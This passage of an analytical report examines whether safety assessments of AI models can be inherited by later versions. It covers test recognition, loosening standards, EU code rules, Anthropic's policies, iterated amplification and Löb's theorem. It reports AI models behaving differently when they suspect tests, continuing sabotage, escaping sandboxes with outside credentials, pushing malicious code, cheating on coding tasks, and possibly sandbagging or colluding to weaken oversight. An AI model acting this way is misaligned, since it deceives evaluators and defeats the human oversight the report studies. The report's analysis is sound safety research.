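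The newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement. An earlier UK AISI comparison came with a similar warning about test recognition. In that comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued a sabotage attempt, while Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time.

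Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes its targets do not exist may attack them more readily than it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this belief from the suspicion of an alignment test, because the belief may raise the measured rate of misbehaviour while the suspicion may lower it. A developer therefore cannot assume that the error is always in the same direction.

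The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to compare only the runs in which neither version mentions being tested, but models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, yet when researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it correctly identified alignment as a purpose 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The runs left after this filtering may also be unusual, for example because their scenarios are the most realistic.

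Experiments give better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing test-related reasoning in a model's train of thought changed how often the model acted covertly, which points to a causal effect. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. A developer could apply such an adjustment to both the old and new versions and compare the results, although it might affect other behaviour too.

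How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test seems to vary. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and knowledge about tests picked up in training may have the same effect even when the model doesn't mention it. But Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such mentions made little difference to the behaviour of reasoning models. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. An estimate of the effect in one model is therefore a poor guide to its size in the next.

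cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for leaving out this estimate. Using readings of the model's internal state, Anthropic found that test recognition shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, its system card gives little or no indication of whether the model's behaviour got better or worse as a result, or by how much. A reader who wants to compare Mythos 5.2 with an earlier Claude model would need both figures.

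### How the standard moved before Challenger

Even if the measurement stays the same, the standard for passing can loosen. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed it failed in the cold.

The boosters' design did not allow for any damage to these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. The shuttle had returned safely, and so did later flights with similar damage. NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned past a main ring and damaged its backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

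Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that should not damage it. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers do not understand what caused the crack or how deep the next one will be.

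The safe flights were also weak evidence. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only that the chance of losing a shuttle was below about 12% per flight, and only for similar conditions. Challenger launched in much colder weather. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature for which they had flight experience. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

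The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers were not knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Each time engineers found signs of damage, they analysed them, argued that the risk was acceptable, and recorded the decision through NASA's normal procedures. The next review started from the damage the last one had accepted. If Vaughan is right, another review of the same kind would not have helped much.

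An AI developer's limit could move in the same way. Suppose a version with 1.1% harmful answers gets an exception to a 1% limit, and no serious incident follows. A version at 1.2% is then only slightly above a level that seems to have proved safe. Comparing each version with its predecessor makes this gradual change easy to miss. A developer can guard against it by writing the limit down before testing and refusing to treat an uneventful release as a reason to raise it. New evidence about how much harm the answers cause might justify a higher limit, but the developer should then record it as a new standard, not as another pass under the old one.

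### What it costs to keep scores comparable

The most direct remedy is to rerun old versions on the new test. With a test of 31,000 items, the size needed in the running example, rerunning five old versions means collecting and judging another 155,000 answers. Rerunning only the first version and the predecessor requires fewer answers and still measures both the total change and the latest step. If only the judge changes, the developer can have the new judge mark saved answers from the old versions instead of rerunning them.

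Keeping some test items secret makes leaks less likely, and keeping them fixed allows direct comparison over many versions. But outsiders can't check a result from a test they can't see. Fixed items also become outdated, so the developer needs to add new ones at each update, as RADE proposes. Reporting scores on the old and new items separately helps detect leaks. If a model improves on the old items but not on new ones of the same kind, the old ones may have leaked.

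Kaplan's method for calibrating a test is based on how laboratories check a scale. The tester first compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should differ only by noise. The tester then damages models by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. With a few hundred answers per model, Kaplan could detect changes of 3 to 11 percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

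That resolution is far too coarse for a margin of 0.1 points. Even distinguishing a 0.4% failure rate from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Rewording the same questions is a poor way to collect them, because answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the 4,000 answers to as many as 12,000. A single overall score also hid changes in a preliminary run on seven aspects of alignment, where two aspects shifted but the overall score stayed the same.

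Monitoring real use can reveal problems that no test covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only after they have reached users. It also depends on following what a model is doing, often by having another model read its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report from December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. A drop in detected problems may therefore mean that the monitor is missing more of them. Developers can check by planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many the monitor catches for each version.

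Fast releases leave less time for all of this work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and soaring computing costs are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Tests of old versions are an obvious thing to cut, since they reveal nothing new about the model about to launch.

### A single index of drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a cheaper way to track change. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's current answer to a task with its first answer:

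GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The index always compares a model's answers with those of the first version rather than the previous one. Its semantic part estimates how far the meaning has moved, its lexical part compares the words, its structural part compares length and layout, and its distributional part compares the overall spread of recent answers with the original spread. If the index passes a threshold, 0.44 in the experiments, the process stops.

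Sahoo and colleagues tested the index with a small Qwen model on 189 programming, mathematics and factual tasks, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. Average quality rose by 13%, and the average index was 0.335. They call the result of each cycle an improved model, but their procedure puts feedback on the previous answer into a new prompt, and they mention no retraining. The experiment therefore shows how a model's answers change when it revises them, and provides little evidence about drift between trained versions.

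The index also measures how much answers change, not whether the changes are harmful. If the only change to an answer is a drug dose going from 5 mg to 50 mg, the index would probably barely move. Replacing a wrong answer with a longer, correct one could raise it considerably. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first version is misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point. They also did not run the same process without their safeguards, so it is unclear how much drift the safeguards prevented.

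Several of the paper's reported results conflict. One passage reports that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning that their quality stopped changing, but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. A later passage gives 91.5%, the results table gives 91.0%, and a figure caption gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge. The paper also reports 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for every task, although tasks were supposed to stop when they converged. If 173 tasks had stopped after the reported average of 8.2 cycles and the other 16 had run to the 20-cycle limit, the total would be about 1,740.

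The figures for lost quality have a similar problem. The paper reports 170 regressions, 117 of them in a single task, and gives a rate of 0.7% without that task, but the remaining 53 regressions would be 1.4% of the remaining cycles. Until Sahoo and colleagues resolve these conflicts, the results only weakly support their claim that the method keeps a self-improving system stable.

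## Deciding whether a more capable model can inherit an earlier assessment

A model that misbehaves no more often than its predecessor can still be more dangerous. It may do more damage when it misbehaves, reach more systems, or be used by more people. This limits how much of an earlier assessment developers can reuse, because they usually release new versions to do things the old ones could not.

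### Behaviour, capability and exposure

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the sources of serious risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people. Affordances are what its situation allows, and the code groups them with other circumstances, such as the number of users and the level of human oversight. Together, these determine the model's exposure, meaning how much it can reach and how often it acts.

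A simple estimate of total harm multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of harmful actions × average damage per harmful action

A comparison of behaviour measures only the middle one. In this invented example, the new model takes half as many harmful actions per task, but the worst of them does ten times as much damage:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 1 |
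| Share of these that cause the worst harm | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of the worst harm | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cost of any other harmful action | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost per 10,000 tasks | about $22,000 | about $101,000 |

The new model would pass a non-regression test that counts harmful actions, yet its expected harm per task is 4.6 times the earlier model's. Its rate of harmful actions would have to fall to about one in 46,000 tasks to bring expected harm per task back to the earlier level. If customers also give the new model three times as many tasks, total expected harm is almost 14 times the earlier model's.

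Whether the new model breaks an absolute limit depends on how the developer worded the limit. Disasters that cost at least $1 million fall from two per million tasks to one, while those that cost at least $5 million rise from zero to one per million.

More capability doesn't always mean more risk. A model that programs better makes fewer accidental mistakes, and both defenders and attackers can use its ability to find software flaws. But a new ability undermines any earlier assessment that relied on the model lacking it.

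### Similar behaviour in stronger Claude models

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. But according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 was far better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The judgement about biological risk was also much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 therefore could not inherit the older model's risk rating in these areas on the basis of similar behaviour alone. In the cybersecurity test the following month, Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, so a low overall score did not rule out harmful behaviour in a particular setting.

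Later tests show a large improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but only a small difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic would need about 96,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 percentage points, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

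Mythos 5.2 is also more capable than Opus 5.5. In a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The sandbox test does not measure damage, but if the average violation by Mythos 5.2 does over 6% more damage than one by Opus 5.5, that outweighs the 0.2-point improvement in its violation rate. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the results come from controlled testing, so they don't show how often customers would see such violations. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its low violation rate harder to interpret.

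Exposure to the model's capabilities changed too. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Mythos to approved organisations and as Fable, with stricter safeguards, to everyone. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, so the strongest model now answers more of these requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the extra requests are probably harmless ones that Fable 5.1 blocked by mistake. Comparing the two models without their safeguards could not test this. The new version is also cheaper and up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so people may use it more.

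### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code of practice sets out when a developer can rely on one model's assessment for another model. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

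That chapter covers the most advanced models. Before releasing one, the developer has to identify and analyse its serious risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Appendix 2 relaxes some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The comparison is risk by risk, so a model may qualify for relaxed duties on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

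A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and the AI Office has its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

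The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The benchmarks only need to be lightweight, and they evidently measure capability, since the code treats lower scores as safer. The code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but a clearly more capable model cannot qualify. If the vulnerability test counts as a relevant benchmark, Mythos 5.2 could not use Opus 5.5 as its reference for cyberattacks. The rule is better suited to cases like Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic compared with a stronger model in the same family.

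A new model may be more capable than the earlier one even if their benchmark scores are equal. Suppose both models answer 60% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly. If the developer treats the scores as independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the new model's real gain is about five percentage points. The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover such uncertainty but doesn't specify how wide.

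A model can also qualify more easily if testers fail to draw out its abilities or if it deliberately underperforms, because it will look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. The code's general rules for evaluations require developers to minimise both problems.

If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't need to have independent outside evaluators assess it before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the model's report. If it qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still gives the AI Office a justification of how both models meet the criteria. But the exemption from outside evaluation depends on the developer's own finding that the new model is no more dangerous, which is something an outside evaluator would check.

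### Old reference models and the length of the chain

A model released before the code can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment. This resembles the treatment of older medical devices under substantial equivalence, but the loophole is smaller because a developer cannot use it if they have reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable. The loophole also shrinks over time, because a model from early 2025 can only be the reference for models that are no more than about as capable, and fewer new frontier models will meet that condition each year.

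The code also appears to limit chains to one link. Suppose that model A completes the full assessment, and model B skips outside evaluation because it qualifies as similarly safe. B can serve as the reference for model C only if B has itself completed the full assessment, and it seems not to have. If B later loses its status, the developer must complete the parts of the assessment that B was exempt from, which implies that they are still missing. On this reading, the developer has to compare C directly with A. Small gains then cannot add up unnoticed, because every model that relies on a comparison is close to one that completed the full assessment.

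A developer could reply that the exemptions are part of the process, so B completed everything the code required of it. C could then rely on B, and a fourth model on C. If the developer disregarded a gain of one percentage point in each comparison, the tenth model after A could be ten points more capable than A. The one-link reading fits the wording better, but it is an interpretation. The European Commission's overview of the code doesn't settle the question, but it mentions a taskforce that could. The taskforce is made up of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, and is meant to make the code's application coherent.

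If A loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or to complete everything it skipped for B. That is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. The developer may have to act sooner. A serious incident involving a similar model can be a reason to update B's report within a reasonable time, and if B's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withdraw B as necessary.

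### When developers reassess

Developers also have their own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in 2023, and that 11 others have adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Google, as signatories of the EU code, have also agreed to assess their most advanced models before release and to update the reports on their most capable ones at least every six months, with the exceptions above.

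Anthropic's rules have changed considerably:

| Policy | When Anthropic reassesses |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Every three months |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training |
| July 2026 | Every three to six months, and separately for a public model significantly more capable than all those already analysed |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The 2024 change came after one round of evaluations finished three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the models' abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval was meant to avoid rushed work.

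Under Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below fixed thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still calls for an estimate of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, but the trigger for analysing a single model between reports is whether it is "significantly more capable", a relative standard that the policy does not quantify.

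Many small gains might never set off this trigger. Suppose a gain of 10 points on a capability index counts as significant, and each release gains 4 points. If Anthropic analyses each model's risks in its system card, the next model is always only 4 points above the best one already analysed. If gains were instead measured from the last model to get a full assessment, the third release would be 12 points higher and would need its own full assessment. Anthropic used such a fixed reference when it promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that clearly exceed Opus 4.5. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to catch gradual gains through its regular reports.

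Commentators disagree about this flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it the policy's fundamental design principle and says the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

### Earlier models in the 2026 risk reports

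Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, draws on experience with earlier models, as the February 2026 report did. It adds evidence about the new model's training and about capabilities that would matter if the model were misaligned, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people cannot read. Adding this evidence is a sounder way to use an earlier record for a more capable model, because the record then supports only an expectation about behaviour.

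Three days later, Anthropic clarified the update. Its red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. Some statements about risk covered only alignment failures similar to those found in Mythos Preview, not all future ones. A later safety argument that relies on the April conclusions has to stay within these limits.

The August report raised the misalignment rating to "low" and discussed "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. Because the most recent earlier model isn't always the strongest,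 a developer who compares a new model only with its predecessor can misjudge how far it goes beyond anything already assessed.

In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 gave two reasons for rating the risk from automated AI research as low. Anthropic found that the model was well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". The comparison with human researchers sets a fairly stable limit, but a model can stay on a rising trend until it passes any level of risk. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, produced findings consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

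### What outside reviewers make of the comparisons

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November system card for Mythos 5.2 (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable, and then decides by feel whether it crosses a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low.

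One of Mowshowitz's examples is a biology trial in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed pervasive failures of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the next biological threshold, but wants to know what result would have. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, and he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Two more gains of the same proportion would bring the estimate to about 48 working days, though each would look much like the one Anthropic has already accepted.

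He disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. A few days before his review, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which is different from a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI had made it much faster than it would otherwise have been. METR's figures alone therefore don't show that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. Anthropic records its revisions openly and admits that this threshold has been hard to define, but a reader comparing "not crossed" in two reports still has to check that both used the same definition.

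The disagreement also affects outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy guarantees an external review of a risk report only if the report has major redactions and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. A trust that helps govern the company can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic says it is working to make external reviews routine. For now, Anthropic's own decision about whether a model crosses the threshold largely determines whether outsiders can examine the full evidence for that decision.

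### Triggers for a full assessment

The EU code requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model would no longer hold. A developer using a chained argument could do the same, and require a full assessment when any of these things happens:

- A relevant capability score exceeds that of the last fully assessed model by more than a set amount.
- The model gets new tools, wider permissions, more computing power per task or many more users.
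- The model or a similar one causes a serious incident or a near miss. Related models may share the flaw behind it.
- A safeguard or test turns out to be weaker than the assessment assumed.
- The developer changes the training method in a way that the earlier evidence does not cover.
- The margins accepted since the last full assessment add up to the distance that was left before the limit.

In a full assessment, the code lets developers keep the parts of earlier work that are still appropriate. If a developer triggers the assessment by changing the model, the code requires the developer to complete it before putting the changed model on the market. Anthropic's policy also covers models that it uses only internally. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model already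 analysed. A slow determination therefore delays the analysis.

### The case for and against fixed intervals

Triggers for reassessment depend on someone noticing a change and judging it important, and that person often wants the release to go ahead. Reassessing on a fixed date removes that choice. It also catches gradual changes that set off no trigger, such as users relying on a model for more serious decisions or attackers learning to get around its safeguards. Outside reviewers can also plan for a fixed date.

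The main objection to fixed assessment intervals is that risk does not depend on how much time has passed. A developer may release a much stronger model the day after an assessment, while another model may go six months without significant change. The code allows for the second case by waiving the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. Short intervals can also make assessments worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month rule. Rushed testers are more likely to miss dangerous abilities, so their errors will tend to make models look safer than they are.

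When assessments are far apart, developers have to rely on old evidence. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026, a gap that Mowshowitz considers quite long at the current pace. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the evidence in the latest one could be seven months old before the next appears. For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggested an expert analysis every couple of years, which would be far too slow for these models.

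An interval therefore works best as a maximum. The developer does a full assessment when a trigger occurs or the time runs out, whichever comes first, and then restarts the interval. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy worked roughly like this, with a limit on compute as well as time. The time limit covers improvements from better prompts and tools, which a compute limit would miss, and the compute limit keeps a developer from making several large jumps before the next assessment.

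## Trusting a version that its predecessor built or checked

In the arguments so far, people decide whether an update is safe, even if they use automated tools. But developers increasingly let models help build and test their successors. The evidence for one step claim then comes from a model whose safety depends on the previous step claim. If the earlier claim was false, the later one may be too, because a misaligned model could overlook flaws in its successor or add new ones.

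Some researchers nevertheless hope that such a chain could extend safety to systems far more capable than people. An aligned model, meaning one that tries to do what its developers want, would align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same for the next model, and so on.

### Iterated amplification

The best-known plan of this kind is iterated amplification, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It alternates between two operations. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current model, splitting each question into parts for the copies to work on. This team is slow and expensive, but it can do more than a single copy. In distillation, the developer trains a new model to imitate the team. The new model is faster and cheaper, and its copies become the assistants in the next round. With H for the person and Aₙ for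 the model after n rounds:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Christiano compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations finds better moves than the network would alone. Training the network to predict the results of the search improves the network, which improves the next search. The rules of Go determine who has won, so training can correct a network that drifts towards bad moves. Most questions people would want to ask a powerful AI have no such rules to determine whether an answer is right.

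The base case is a weak model that people can check. The inductive step assumes that a team built from aligned models is aligned, and that a model trained to imitate an aligned team is aligned too. Both assumptions have to hold in every round, so a chain of 50 rounds has 100 places where it could fail.

Preserving human values exactly through so many rounds would be very hard. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) therefore argues for preserving a simpler property. A corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. An AI with slightly wrong goals would normally pass them on to any successor it built, but a corrigible AI would want its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want the next system to understand them better.

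Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that designs that start close enough to corrigibility should move closer over time. Without such a basin, any small error in developing AI could lead to failure. If Christiano is right, small errors do not add up, and the chain only has to avoid large ones. He concedes that this picture is simplified and informal, and that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin.

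### The case for small gaps

The September 2025 essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The essay argues that nobody would ever have to align a system much more capable than themselves. People would align a model that can do year-long research projects, that model would build one that can do two-year projects, and so on. If the length doubled each time, the sixth successor could handle 64-year projects.

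The essay suggests two ways for a one-year model to check a two-year model. Many copies of the weaker model could work together to grade the stronger one. They could also give it problems they already have the answers to, such as forecasting past events that the stronger model has not seen.

One objection is that dividing a large leap into small steps does not shorten the total distance. The essay replies that checking grows with capability, because more capable models can also put more work into oversight. This addresses the amount of checking but not its quality. If both models have the same blind spot, the older one may never find the flaw, however long it works.

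The base case is also disputed. The essay's argument requires only a model that reliably follows instructions on year-long research projects, not one that people could trust with unlimited power. A commenter replied that reliable instruction-following at that length would already solve much of alignment, and that Claude models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. The essay acknowledges that models able to do such research might scheme against their developers by default.

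### Clymer's conditions for handing over safety work

In 2025, Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, proposed two conditions for letting AI agents carry out safety work without meaningful human oversight. The agents must be better than the people they replace at everything the work requires. They must also be more trustworthy, which means they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will remain so until the work is done.

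Clymer expects the first condition to be easier to check. Researchers could work with the agents for months and see who turns out to be right more often. They could also remove a recent year of AI safety research from the training data and test whether the agents rediscover its results. For the second condition, Clymer offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

- The agents are roughly aligned and will keep one another aligned.
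- Automated safeguards would stop the agents from doing serious harm even if they were misaligned.
- Models have already done so much supervised research on whether to hand over the work that further human research would change little.
- The agents have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for reporting one another.

The first argument is an explicit induction. If the agents initially keep themselves as safe as human overseers would, they should be equally able to do so at the next stage and every later one. Clymer adds that the agents must be no more likely to fail together than agents and human overseers would be. A single persuasive idea could change the values of every copy of a model, whereas a human overseer might notice it spreading and object.

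The argument about safeguards has a similar structure, but it also includes a condition for stopping. At each stage, the agents test whether the safeguards are strong enough to ensure that the next test will be reliable. If a test fails, work pauses until the developer has another way to justify continuing.

Clymer compares the agents with human overseers, not with an absolute limit on risk. This comparison is reasonable if the developer's only choice is who does the checking. But if human overseers would fail to keep later systems safe, agents that do no better would fail too.

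A developer can also hand over work to AIs without deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. Clymer imagines a researcher who must still approve every release while agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. Reviewing each task for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours a day, the work of more than 300 full-time reviewers. The researcher would still decide whether to approve each release but would have little choice except to trust the agents.

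### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), which includes Christiano's replies, argues that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned. Yudkowsky uses the philosopher John Searle's example of a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. This person could not use the rule book to order the food they like, because they do not know what the Chinese symbols mean. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, thousands of well-meaning agents who each see a small piece of a problem cannot control the result if none of them understands it.

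Yudkowsky asks how agents that work for only one day, just long enough to learn algebra, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might succeed by mechanically running a program they do not understand, but their good intentions would not carry over to the program. Christiano answers that misalignment comes from specific pressures in a system. For example, if the team searches a huge number of possible answers for the one its members like best, it may find one that fools them. He wants to increase the team's ability without such searches, and agrees that the plan fails if this is impossible.

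Whether this is possible depends on how far hard thinking can be divided into parts that weaker agents understand. Christiano wanted to settle this by experiment. In 2018 he thought inventing new algorithms was far beyond what machine learning could do. That is no longer true, but developers did not get to this point by combining agents that each work for a day, so how far the work can be divided is still disputed.

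Yudkowsky's other main objection is that distillation could introduce hidden behavior. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Similarly, an imitation of a trustworthy person that is only good enough to pass human inspection could include any extra behavior that people cannot detect. An exact imitation would avoid this problem, but producing one would probably take an AI more capable than the person, so the developer would need a way to trust a very powerful system before the first round.

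Christiano agrees that exact imitation is implausible and proposes two other protections. A more capable overseer with access to the model's internal workings would look for harmful side effects, and developers would search for situations where the model might behave especially badly. But the overseer has to be made by amplifying an earlier model. If one round produces a misaligned model, the overseer for the next round may be misaligned too.

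Safety checks can also be too slow. Yudkowsky describes an earlier version of the plan that trained a million predictors and compared their answers to catch dishonest ones. Christiano agrees that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and thinks even a tenfold slowdown is "almost totally doomed". The plan therefore needs checks fast enough that developers will still run them when competitors do not.

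Yudkowsky would be more interested in the plan if imperfect imitations of people were still good, and if imperfect imitations of teams of those imitations were too. These two conditions are the step claims for the first two rounds. Christiano calls the objections legitimate difficulties but sees no reason to think they are as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

### Why an agent that relies on proof cannot trust its equal

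In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a precisely stated version of the problem. Their agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft of the work.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Because the agent cannot list everything the successor will do, it needs a general guarantee. For every action b, it must prove in T:

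if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, blocks this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives it in one line. With □S for "T proves S":

if T proves (□S → S), then T proves S

T can therefore prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. If T could prove this for every statement of the form "this action is safe", it would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

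The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S is true", or □L → S in symbols.

1. Assume that T proves □S → S.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S, because L is equivalent to that. T can also recognise its own proof of L, so it proves □L. Combining the two gives a proof of S.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □S.
4. From steps 1 and 3, T proves □L → S. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
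5. T therefore also proves □L. Together with □L → S, this proves S.

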